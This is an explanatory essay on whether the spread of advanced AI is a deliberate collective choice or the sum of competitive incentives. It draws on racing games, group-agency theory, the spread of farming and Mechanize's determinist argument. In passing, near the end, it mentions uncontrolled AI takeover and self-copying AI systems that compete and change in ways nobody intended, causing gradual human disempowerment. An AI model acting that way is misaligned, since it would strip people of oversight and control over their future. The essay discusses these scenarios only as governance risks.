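# Is the Adoption of Advanced AI a Civilisational Decision or the Sum of Market Incentives?

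## What would make a technology's adoption a decision

Advanced AI is spreading through offices, governments and private life. A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Investors finance these companies, businesses and private users pay for access, and states subsidise and regulate the technology and fear falling behind in it. Some people say that humanity is making a choice, possibly the largest it has ever faced. Others reply that nobody is choosing, because each party follows its own incentives and adoption is the combined result.

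Some people inside and outside the AI industry describe the development of advanced AI as a choice. Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic, said in The Guardian's *Ultimate Risk* (2025) that humanity will have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. He called this "the biggest decision". Frank Landymore summarised Kaplan's view in *Risky Business*: "The choice is ours, in his framing". Nayef Al-Rodhan of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy calls the questions that AI raises "civilisational" in *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity* (2026). In *The choice before us* (2025), a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre discusses superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. He calls talk of its inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate" and urges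 humanity not to build it.

Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, takes the opposite possibility seriously. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one where competition between actors pushes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, had already explored dystopian scenarios in which unguided competition continues to produce complex and intelligent forms of organisation.

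On a third view, which conflicts with both of the others, adopting advanced AI is a decision, but AI companies are making it rather than humanity. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, argues that these companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies unilaterally, without the consent of the people. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, writes that technology leaders promote the story that superintelligence is inevitable.

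These writers disagree partly about the facts and partly about what a decision is. The definition has to come first, because "humanity is choosing" is neither true nor false until someone says what humanity would have to do to choose.

### How small choices add up

In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, a small city in New York State. The trains were slow and uncomfortable, but they ran in all weathers, and nothing else did so reliably. Travellers drove, flew or took the bus when they could, and took the train only when they couldn't. Fares did not bring in enough to keep the service going, and the railway shut the line in May 1959. Commuters were dismayed, according to the retelling in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016).

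Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, made the lost train the central example of his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". Suppose a hundred consumers each choose option x, and their combined choices lead a business to make the large decision X. The same hundred people might not have voted for X if asked directly. The consumer, Kahn wrote, can fall victim to "the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty". A traveller who takes the bus on a sunny Tuesday makes it slightly less likely that there will be a train next winter, but he is choosing only how to travel that day.

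Kahn proposed testing whether such a closure was a mistake by asking each resident how much he would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the line. In an invented example, a thousand residents each spend $20 a year on fares but would pledge $50 to keep the train as a fallback, and the line costs $40,000 a year to run. Fares bring in only $20,000, so the railway closes. The residents valued the line at $50,000 a year, so they are $10,000 a year worse off than if they had kept it and paid for it, even though none of them acted foolishly.

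This is aggregation of local incentives, in which many parties each act for their own reasons and together produce an outcome that none of them chose. The ecologist William Odum found the same pattern in the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts, almost half of which disappeared between 1950 and 1970. Owners converted hundreds of small tracts, one at a time, and nobody considered what should happen to the marshes as a whole.

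AI adoption can be seen as a series of small decisions. A law firm that buys an AI subscription is deciding how to review contracts this year, and a student who opens a chatbot is deciding how to finish an essay tonight. Neither is deciding whether a society should hand much of its mental work to machines. Living Economics, a teaching site, makes the general point that markets offer consumers small decisions, while only governments can offer voters the big ones and often fail to do so.

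Kahn's argument shows that the sum of small choices may differ from what people would have voted for, but it doesn't always. An unchosen outcome can also be good, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued about unplanned order. And in Ithaca, the railway company did make a large decision. It relied on its own accounts, which recorded what travellers spent but not what they would have paid to keep the option of taking the train.

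### Why both firms race when both would rather wait

Unlike Kahn's travellers, who could say they never saw the big question, the parties sometimes see it and still cannot act on it. For example, two firms might each choose between waiting, to make a powerful AI system safer before release, and racing to release it first. In each cell, the first number is Firm A's, and higher numbers are better.

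| | Firm B waits | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B waits, firm A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by racing. Racing gets A one point more in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

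Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest collective action problem. In such problems, each party does best by acting one way, yet all would be better off if all acted otherwise. Better information does not solve the dilemma. The LessWrong essay *On visions of a good future for humanity* notes that coordination problems can be disastrous even when every individual has full information and makes fully optimal decisions.

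Collective restraint tends to get harder as the number of players grows. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, attributes the explanation to the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose a firm gains 2 points by defecting but does 10 points of harm, shared equally by everyone in the group. In a group of two, the firm bears 5 points of that harm and so holds back, but in a group of ten it bears only 1 and so defects. Dasdan applies this logic to AI and proves that a one-off game has a single, bad equilibrium if each player does better by defecting whatever the others do and everyone would gain from universal restraint. He also scores various problems on an index of coordination difficulty, where governing transformative AI ranks above climate change and nuclear weapons. The index is heuristic and rests on his own ratings, so it deserves less weight than the proof.

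The theorem applies to AI only if its payoffs do, which is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that people who favour a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all human work, describe a prisoner's dilemma in which racing dominates, but it rejects their payoffs. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, may bring smaller benefits than claimed, and makes rivals more likely to race too, so it may not benefit even the racer. If the lone racer's payoff in the table above falls from 4 to 2.5, a firm that expects its rival to wait does best by waiting (3 against 2.5), while a firm that expects its rival to race still races. Firms with these payoffs would both wait if they had a reason to trust each other, and giving them that reason is much easier than forcing them to wait.

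There is also no dilemma when racing is better for both players. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each per round, and two who both play safe get only 1 each. Only accumulated risk can make racing the worse choice for both. Over a whole game, mutual safety is worth 59 for every 68 that mutual unsafe play would bring in if the risk were zero, so mutual safety becomes better once the accumulated risk passes 9/68, or about 13 per cent. Two people can accept this model and still disagree about whether AI is a collective action problem, because one puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 20.

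The two firms in the table can also avoid racing if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each promises to wait as long as the other does, and to race for ever after a betrayal. A firm that breaks the deal gets 4 this year and 2 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. If it values next year's payoff at half or more of this year's, it does no better by breaking the deal. This arrangement requires each firm to notice when the other cheats, and there must be a next year in which to punish the cheating. A firm won't expect to face that punishment if it believes the first company to reach superintelligence wins everything.

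### What it takes for a group to decide

Both stories lack a way for the parties to act as one. List and Pettit (2011), in *Group Agency*, argue that group agents exist over and above the individuals who compose them. On their account, a group agent has a picture of the world, a set of aims, and the capacity to act on the two together, as courts and companies do. According to a review of the book, members authorise the group to represent them, act for it "in full awareness for the pursuit of the group's ends", or both. Someone who signs up for a chatbot has neither authorised humanity to represent them nor knowingly acted in pursuit of its ends.

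*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows why a group needs more than its members' opinions, and why its view can't simply be the majority view. To apply the paper's puzzle to AI, suppose three voters agree that they should slow AI down if, and only if, AI is dangerous and a slowdown would work.

| | AI is dangerous | A slowdown would work | So slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | yes | yes | yes |
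| **B** | yes | no | no |
| **C** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit imagine a worse case, in which three employees who own their company are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the device is effective and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee says no to a different question, so every premise passes by two votes to one, yet all three vote against the purchase.

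The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no rule can guarantee group judgments that are complete, consistent and include all their logical consequences if the rule accepts any combination of rational opinions, treats all voters alike and treats all propositions alike. In the three-voter example, the claims "AI is dangerous", "a slowdown would work" and "those two are not both true" each have two supporters, so such a rule must give all three the same verdict. The group contradicts itself if it accepts all three. It also contradicts itself if it rejects all three, because rejecting the third claim commits it to the first two.

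Real groups reach consistent decisions by giving something up. They may let a few people decide, as companies do with their directors. They may vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, in which case the three voters slow AI down, whereas voting on the conclusion alone lets AI continue. They may talk until their opinions line up along a single scale, which makes majority voting consistent. Or they may require a large majority. For three linked propositions, any threshold above two thirds guarantees consistency. Among three voters that means unanimity, and this group would then endorse nothing, a state List and Pettit call "suspended animation".

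Critics of group agency add that voters can game any of these procedures. B opposes a slowdown and can see that a vote on the premises will produce one, so B says that AI is safe. The first premise then fails by two votes to one, and the slowdown is rejected. Some critics conclude that a group has no mind beyond its members' preferences. They may be right about the metaphysics, but the example also reinforces the practical lesson that the same three people with the same three opinions decide differently, or fail to decide, depending on the procedure. A poll in which most people call AI dangerous is evidence of their opinions, but a decision also requires a procedure for combining them.

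### The five-question test

A deliberate collective choice is an outcome settled by a body or procedure that considered alternatives for a whole group and whose decision was then followed. The test below spells this out and is this reference's own synthesis of the ideas above.

1. **Was an alternative open?** Someone must have been able to do otherwise. Technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed course and shapes society more than society shapes it, amounts to answering no.
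2. **Did a body or procedure take up the question for those affected?** A legislature, a treaty conference or a referendum can do this. A company that consults its own accounts has taken up a different question.
3. **Did reasons about the overall outcome help to settle it?** They need only help. Hardly any real decision has a single pure motive.
4. **Did events follow the decision?** A resolution that everyone ignores is an opinion with a date on it.
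5. **Did it hold when someone stood to gain by breaking it?** The gain counts before any penalty, since penalties are part of how groups make decisions hold.

Ithaca had an alternative to closing the line, because on the invented figures its residents valued the train at more than it cost. But no institution considered the question on their behalf, and reasons about the town as a whole played no part in the closure. The answers to the second and third questions are no, so the closure was aggregation, even though one company made a conscious business decision along the way. The city council could instead have debated the line, put a yearly levy of $40 on each resident to a vote, won the vote and kept the trains running. Each resident would still have been better off if the others paid and he didn't. If the levy had survived that temptation, the town would have passed on all five counts.

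The answers can come in degrees, and they can change over time. A ban may hold for thirty years and then collapse.

One objection is that doing nothing is also a choice, so a government that could have stopped a technology and did not has chosen it. Assadi distinguishes competition that some actor set up on purpose, as states do with elections and many markets, from competition that emerges from uncoordinated actions with no common purpose. By this distinction, a parliament has made a decision, and passes the second question, if it weighs the risks of AI and then leaves the matter to the market, but not if it never considers the subject. Assadi also allows that a compromise nobody loves can be a chosen outcome if the main parties could have reached it by bargaining.

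### Deliberate, principled, civilisational

People who ask whether humanity can "choose" its technology often want to know whether a group ever turns down an advantage because taking it would be wrong, which demands more than deliberation. A choice on principle, in this sense, is decided by reasons about what is right or good for all, and it holds even though some party would gain by breaking it.

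The two-firm game shows how collective choice, principle and restraint differ. If the firms sign an enforceable contract to wait because each gets 3 instead of 2, they have chosen deliberately and out of self-interest. A price-fixing cartel does the same at its customers' expense. If Firm A waits alone, knowing that B will race, it accepts 1 when it could have had 2. That may be principled, but it is one firm's conduct, not a collective choice. A group can also deliberate carefully and decide to race. In the hard cases, which mix principle with self-interest, a body adopts a rule for principled reasons and then backs it with fines. A fine of 2 points cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, so a firm whose rival waits now does better by waiting too. The group's choice was principled when it was made, whether people later comply out of conscience, fear or both.

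A civilisational decision is a deliberate collective choice made by humanity, or by enough of it to settle the matter for the rest. How many people are enough depends heavily on what is being decided. One developer and some willing customers may be enough for the world to adopt a technology. Restraint, meaning not developing or not deploying something that some party had reason to want, requires everyone capable of building it to hold back. If each firm independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding back, two firms will both do so about 90 per cent of the time, and ten firms will all do so about 60 per cent of the time.

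So the group that can settle the matter may be tiny, and Torres's complaint applies here. If only a few companies could build superintelligence, an agreement among them might settle the matter for eight billion people. But it would pass the second question only if those companies had taken the matter up on everyone else's behalf, with some standing to do so. Kaplan's "humanity will have to decide" leaves out this condition. Humanity has no governing body, and it has never authorised Anthropic or anyone else to act as one.

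Assadi lists three conditions under which people could choose the long-run future despite competition. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. States could coordinate strongly enough to do the same without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could safely ignore its competitors, making a worldwide decision unnecessary. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing, it must be at least as probable as all three being missing. For example, if the first condition has an even chance of failing, and each later one has an even chance of failing given that those before it have failed, that minimum is one in eight. Assadi does not endorse a particular figure, but argues that anyone who is very confident humanity will choose its future must also be very confident that at least one of the three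 conditions will be met.

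## Farming: a change that spread without being chosen

Until about 12,000 years ago, everyone lived by hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants. Farming began in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East, later arose independently in several other places, and over thousands of years became the way nearly all people fed themselves. No assembly ever debated the change. Assadi uses it as his main historical example of competition producing an outcome that people did not choose.

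### How farmers replaced foragers

Farming produces more food than foraging on the same land, so it can feed more people. Settled life also shortens the gap between births, according to *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India*, which covers the archaeology of the subcontinent. Farming groups therefore grew and needed more land. When they fought foragers for it, they tended to win because there were more of them. On Assadi's account, the foragers then moved away, died or took up farming. This could happen without anyone preferring farming, because even foragers who despised it had neighbours whose numbers had grown through it.

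Ancient DNA supports this account for much of Europe. If European foragers had simply copied farming, the first farmers in each place would have had the same ancestry as the local foragers. *Ancient genomics* describes a farmer who lived in Sweden about 5,000 years ago and was genetically closer to southern Europeans than to today's northern Europeans. Three foragers who lived in Sweden at about the same time were closer to the northerners. The farmer's ancestors had evidently brought farming with them. But Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, attribute the spread of farming through southern Europe to both migration and adoption by local foragers.

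The shift to farming was usually slow. People were growing crops at Mehrgarh, in what is now Pakistan, about 8,500 years ago, but farming became the main source of food in the fertile north of the subcontinent only about 4,000 years ago, and later still in the south.

### Whether farming made people worse off

People may welcome a change they didn't choose. If early farmers had been healthier than foragers, most people might have voted for farming had anyone asked. Assadi thinks they probably wouldn't have, because early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. He cites the geographer Jared Diamond, who called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi adds that it wasn't really a mistake, since no one chose it.

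Much of the evidence comes from skeletons, because adult height partly reflects how well a child ate and how often the child was ill. According to Wells, Pomeroy and Stock (2021), in *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, researchers in the 1980s reported that people became shorter when they took up farming, and later studies have largely confirmed this. Several studies of western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean estimate that height fell by around 10 cm. The usual explanation is that early farmers ate a narrower range of foods, faced a greater risk of famine and caught more infections in their settlements.

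More recent work has found a smaller loss. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, examined 167 prehistoric Europeans and found that early farmers were about 4 cm shorter than earlier foragers. Some of that gap could be genetic, because the migrants who brought farming to Europe may have descended from shorter people. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that European foragers had genes for tallness, and that genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived.

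To separate genes from health, Marciniak and colleagues used each person's DNA to predict their height. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.82 cm shorter than earlier foragers. When they also adjusted for broader ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 12 per cent of the time. The sample included only 23 foragers from before farming, and the DNA predictions explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in height, so the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller.

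Timing is a bigger problem for the gloomy view. Stock and colleagues compared 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions and found that in most regions people were already getting smaller before farming began. In the Levant and China, where people domesticated local species and kept foraging for a long time, body size then stayed fairly stable. In South Asia people became shorter. In Central and Northern Europe they eventually became taller, possibly because they had started drinking milk. Farming alone cannot explain these differences, but it did coincide with setbacks in some places. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes impaired growth in Central and Southeast Europe, followed by a gradual recovery that took 6,000 years.

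Smaller bodies and weaker bones are also hard to interpret. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that early farmers in the central Mediterranean may have grown less because their bodies put the energy into having children instead. Farmers' leg bones were often weaker than foragers', but *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* points out that weaker bones do not necessarily break more often if they are strong enough for the loads they carry.

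Farming probably harmed health in many places, though not everywhere, and by less than the older figures implied. That isn't enough to show how early farmers would have voted. Some may have thought more children and a full granary were worth losing a few centimetres of height. Assadi's judgement is more likely to be right about the foragers who lost their land, since they had the least reason to want the change.

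### People who farmed a little, or stopped

The archaeological record suggests that people kept other ways of getting food for a very long time, rather than becoming locked into farming as soon as they first planted seeds. People in the Levant were already using wild grain about 20,000 years ago, and hunting and gathering remained important there well after the first large villages appeared. Stock and colleagues note that foragers in the Baltic region took up pottery about 7,400 years ago but went on hunting and gathering, and that farming did not become widespread there for another 3,400 years.

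Two well-known books build a larger argument on evidence of this kind. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James Scott points out that some four thousand years separated the first domesticated crops from the first states in Mesopotamia. In between, people combined farming, herding, fishing and foraging as it suited them. Scott argues that early states favoured grain because officials could easily see, measure and tax it, and that many subjects ran away when they could. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow describe communities that moved in and out of farming on purpose. One example is Britain, where the ancestors of Stonehenge's builders took up cereals, then largely abandoned them from about 3300 BC and went back to gathering hazelnuts, while keeping their cattle and pigs.

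These authors are right that people made choices about farming, and that some chose against it, but that doesn't show that anyone chose the overall result. A simple model shows how far the overall result can be from the choices individuals face. Suppose the number of foragers in a region stays level while the number of farmers grows by 5 per cent per generation, and farmers start out as 1 per cent of the population. After one generation they are 1.05 per cent, a change that nobody would notice. After about 190 generations, or roughly 4,700 years, they are 99 per cent.

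If one in 200 farmers in the model goes back to foraging each generation, farmers still end up as about 90 per cent of the population. If one in 40 does, their share levels off at just under half. How much the reversals mattered therefore depends on how common they were compared with the farmers' extra growth, which a list of striking examples can't show. The model also leaves out fighting over land, which would have pushed the farmers' share higher.

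Going back also became harder as populations grew. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. The first few families to plant crops there can stop whenever they like. Once 500 people live there, at least 400 would have to leave or starve if everyone returned to foraging. Their ancestors gave up that option without ever deciding to, by planting crops and having children.

The five-question test gives different results for a village and for humanity as a whole. A village often had an open alternative, and its members may well have argued about it and acted on what they agreed. For humanity, the answer to the first question is no, because Stone Age people could not coordinate across continents. No body considered whether to adopt farming on behalf of everyone affected, so reasons about the overall outcome could not help settle the matter, and there was no decision for events to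 follow. On the fifth question, a group's decision to keep foraging often failed to hold once farming neighbours wanted its land. The worldwide spread of farming was an aggregation of local incentives, though it included many real decisions.

### Why choice looks freer up close

In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who went on to lead frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a general explanation for such cases, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies try out many ways of living, and at first they can adopt a new technology or ignore it. But if one society uses the technology to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to it. Dafoe told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that technology opens a door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

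Dafoe thinks this explains why scholars of technology disagree so much about human control. Those who study one invention closely, reading letters and minutes, find people with ideas and rivalries who could have acted differently, while those who compare societies over centuries find that trends continue whatever individuals intended. Dafoe compares the two groups to people studying water. One watches ripples and correctly attributes them to the wind or thrown stones, while another records sea levels around the world and correctly notices that they follow the Moon.

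Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years from the early seventeenth century. The Japanese already had firearms, but the government brought the gunsmiths together in one place and, by his account, paid them not to make guns, so that the country eventually lost the technology. Historians dispute how completely the guns disappeared, but Japan did fall far behind the West militarily, and it did not suffer for this until 1853. That year Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within about 15 years a revolution had replaced the regime, and Japan set out to learn everything it could from the West. The shoguns had made a real decision, and it lasted two centuries, until a foreign power was both able and willing to overturn it.

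The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and hardly sets its housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has weakened, but argued that people also respond to threats in advance, much as an engineer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for the aeroplane to crash. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a government modernises without any visible threat, historians can attribute the change either to anticipated competition or to a belief in progress, and Dafoe concedes that telling the two apart is a problem of method. His mechanism is most convincing where the pressure was visible, as it was for Japan in 1853 and for foragers whose neighbours wanted their land.

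### What it would take to choose the future

Farming spread when nobody could have organised a worldwide choice. Nobody set up the contest between farmers and foragers the way people set up elections and many markets, so its outcome counts as unchosen. Assadi asks whether a worldwide choice will always be impossible. The evolutionary future he describes could be good, but it would differ significantly and lastingly from what the most powerful actors would have chosen beforehand.

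The first of his three conditions for avoiding such a future is a world government with a monopoly on legitimate force. Political units have tended to grow, but no state has ruled the whole world. A world government might form if states handed over power voluntarily, or if one country conquered the rest after a burst of growth. Assadi says the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to perhaps 95. If that country outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, its share would be closer to 75 per cent, though that might be enough.

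Strong multilateral coordination, by contrast, has some precedents. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing without an outside authority. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each day they moved along by one spot, so that everyone had a turn at the best places. States also limited the use of CFCs, which were damaging the ozone layer.

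Coordination between rival states is usually harder, partly because they cannot bind themselves to keep a deal. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could divide the land 60–40 and avoid fighting, but the weaker country has to worry that its rival, now stronger, will come back for the remaining 40. Large deposits that a country forfeits if it cheats might help. Better technology for checking compliance might too, although cheats can also use technology. A programming contest in 2015 asked entrants to write innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads that would secretly give false results. The winning program could let an object with a tiny amount of nuclear material pass for a real warhead.

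Some places have also had a strong defensive advantage in the past. The Andaman Islanders could go on foraging for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. The sea also protected Tokugawa Japan until steamships arrived.

Assadi's lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future is the chance that all three conditions fail. As an illustration, suppose there is a 0.7 chance that no world government emerges, a 0.6 chance that strong coordination fails given that, and a 0.8 chance that defence gains no decisive advantage given both failures. The bound is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.34. The true probability could be higher because a world government might exist and still fail to steer events, or might collapse and leave competing states behind.

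The minimum of 0.34 depends on an evolutionary future being certain if all three conditions fail. If it is only 50 per cent likely in that case, the minimum falls to about 0.17. There is reason to doubt that it is certain, since unplanned competition might happen to produce a world people like. Many customs and institutions also survive today although they seem to bring no competitive advantage. Assadi acknowledges this, but suspects that their survival depends on unusual wealth and rapid change, which may not last. The minimum also depends on humanity surviving and staying in control for long enough. If there is a 20 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct or uncontrolled AI takes over first, the minimum falls to 0.27.

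Advanced AI could raise or lower the probability. AI systems that copy themselves and compete for work might gradually change in ways that nobody intended, and people might lose influence without any sudden takeover, which other writers call gradual disempowerment. But AI systems that do not age or die could enforce agreements and preserve a society's values for a very long time. This might help bring about what some call the "choice transition", from a world shaped by selection to one shaped by decisions.

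Assadi does not conclude that people should start building a world government. A global tyranny might be exceptionally stable, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and its subjects would have no better-run country to compare it with. He also sees a difficulty with preventing an evolutionary future by other means, since any reason to think that competition overrides deliberate decisions is also a reason to doubt that a deliberate decision will stop it.

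## The argument that AI's course is already fixed

Assadi worries about the power of competition to override decisions. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the three founders of the AI start-up Mechanize, treat it as close to a law. They apply technological determinism to AI in *The future of AI is already written*, arguing that humanity is bound to end up with much the same technologies, "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to the ship's captain people like to picture. Barriers can hold the water up for a while, they write, but "only delay the inevitable".

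The founders have a financial interest in the answer. Their launch statement, *Mechanize, Inc*, says the company will build simulated workplaces and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". It describes the potential market as "absurdly large", since the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. The essay itself ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The belief that nobody can stop automation is convenient for a company that sells it, but the argument could still be right.

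### From lenses to full automation

The argument starts from the undisputed fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope, for example, before someone had learned to grind lenses. Players of strategy games call a diagram of such dependencies a tech tree. Asterisk's *The universal tech tree* describes an attempt to draw the real one, with all the major innovations in history on a timeline and the connections between them. Barnett and his co-founders go further and claim that people discover this tree but don't shape it, and they offer two kinds of evidence.

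One piece of evidence is that inventors working independently often produce the same thing at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the process still used to smelt the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The founders conclude that invention follows quickly once the ingredients exist. They estimate that the computing power needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

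The other kind of evidence is that isolated societies end up alike. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples had irrigated fields, street grids, money, the number zero, tax officials and professional armies. The founders infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

They then have to explain why people have held some technologies back. Countries can do without nuclear power because coal, gas and dams generate electricity at a similar cost. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so countries that ban it give up little for now. They say restraint fails when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers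 took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and the effort collapsed within five years.

On this view, advanced AI offers that kind of advantage because a machine could in principle do any task. A country that refused it would soon fall far behind. The argument also holds that people could not settle for AI that only assists workers. Firms will build cleaning robots, for example, because a thousand of them can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, while a vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room.

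The argument depends mostly on its last steps. If competition forces everyone to adopt whatever is hugely advantageous, as Dafoe's account of military and economic rivalry suggests, then historical examples such as Aztec street grids hardly matter. The history is meant to rule out other paths technology could take, and much of it can be checked.

### How often people invent the same thing twice

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 simultaneous discoveries in 1922, and Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). Merton thought such duplication was "in principle the dominant pattern", a line the Mechanize essay quotes. But these lists can't show how common duplication is unless someone also counts the ideas that only one person had.

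Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to do that. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, someone else got there first in about 2.5 per cent of cases. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in one database, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Patents show far less duplication. Until 2013 American law favoured the first person to invent something over the first to apply, so the patent office had to settle rival claims. It issued 1,329 decisions on such claims from 1998 to 2014, equivalent to about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

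Clancy uses these figures to ask what would happen if the original discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea is 3 per cent in any year, the chance that nobody does so for twenty years is 0.97 to the power of 20, or 54 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it is 67 per cent. If a typical paper had never been written, its idea would therefore probably still be unpublished two decades later.

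But typical papers don't change the world, and important ones attract more competitors. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that it is still missing after twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge are robust, but the less central ones are not. The most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people were looking for them.

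Wars and political divisions also test the idea that separate groups of scientists would make roughly the same discoveries in roughly the same order. After the First World War broke out, scientists' citations to work from the other side fell by 85 per cent from their pre-war level, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for twenty years, then found that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. These differences are hard to reconcile with a roughly fixed order of discovery. But Clancy adds that the Soviet collapse, which let these ideas flow freely, had no clear large effect on the quality of mathematics. Perhaps the most important ideas had already crossed the Iron Curtain, or both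 sides had found them independently.

For AI today, the evidence mostly favours Mechanize. Everyone can see that advanced AI would matter, many well-funded teams are working on it, and if one of them closed tomorrow, the others would probably get there. The evidence is weaker that AI had to arrive when it did. In *Technocalvinism*, a section-by-section reply to Mechanize's essay, Drago points to several early choices. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have made more money. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return, and most people there did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can verify that estimate, but these were bets on an idea that looked much less certain at the time, the kind for which Clancy finds the least redundancy.

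### What the Aztecs can prove

The Mechanize essay lists the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Drago answers that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago is unconvinced, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows and the Incas had pack llamas that might have pulled carts. He adds that the Romans' exceptionally durable concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. He also notes that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states, because people there solved coordination problems in other ways.

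The Aztec comparison is also selective. The Spanish arrived with ocean-going ships, steel and guns, while the Aztecs did not smelt iron, which people in Eurasia had been doing for more than two thousand years. The Aztecs might eventually have developed iron smelting, but such a long lag is hard to reconcile with the claim that invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist.

Drago takes these cases to mean either that societies have some choice over their technology or that they don't always invent the best one. The second reading is often more likely. No Aztec council is known to have debated the cart and rejected it. History can take an unexpected path without anyone choosing it, and a technology that nobody thought to use fails the five-question test, just as one that spread by competition does.

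A determinist might reply that only truly technological civilisations count as evidence. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, looked for a fair way to draw that line in 2026 and didn't find one. Maas, in *No True Scotland*, considers five candidates:

- **Familiar trappings**, such as pyramids, roads and armies. If monuments are what makes a society a civilisation, the finding that all civilisations built monuments is circular.
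- **Lasting art.** This favours peoples who built in stone. The Kushan, near modern Peshawar, put up wooden towers at least 400 feet tall, which lightning eventually burned to the ground.
- **The welfare of the people.** This would exclude oppressive empires, whose inventions obviously belong in a history of technology.
- **Survival against rivals.** Well-equipped states sometimes fell to enemies who lacked their technology, as in the collapse at the end of the Bronze Age.
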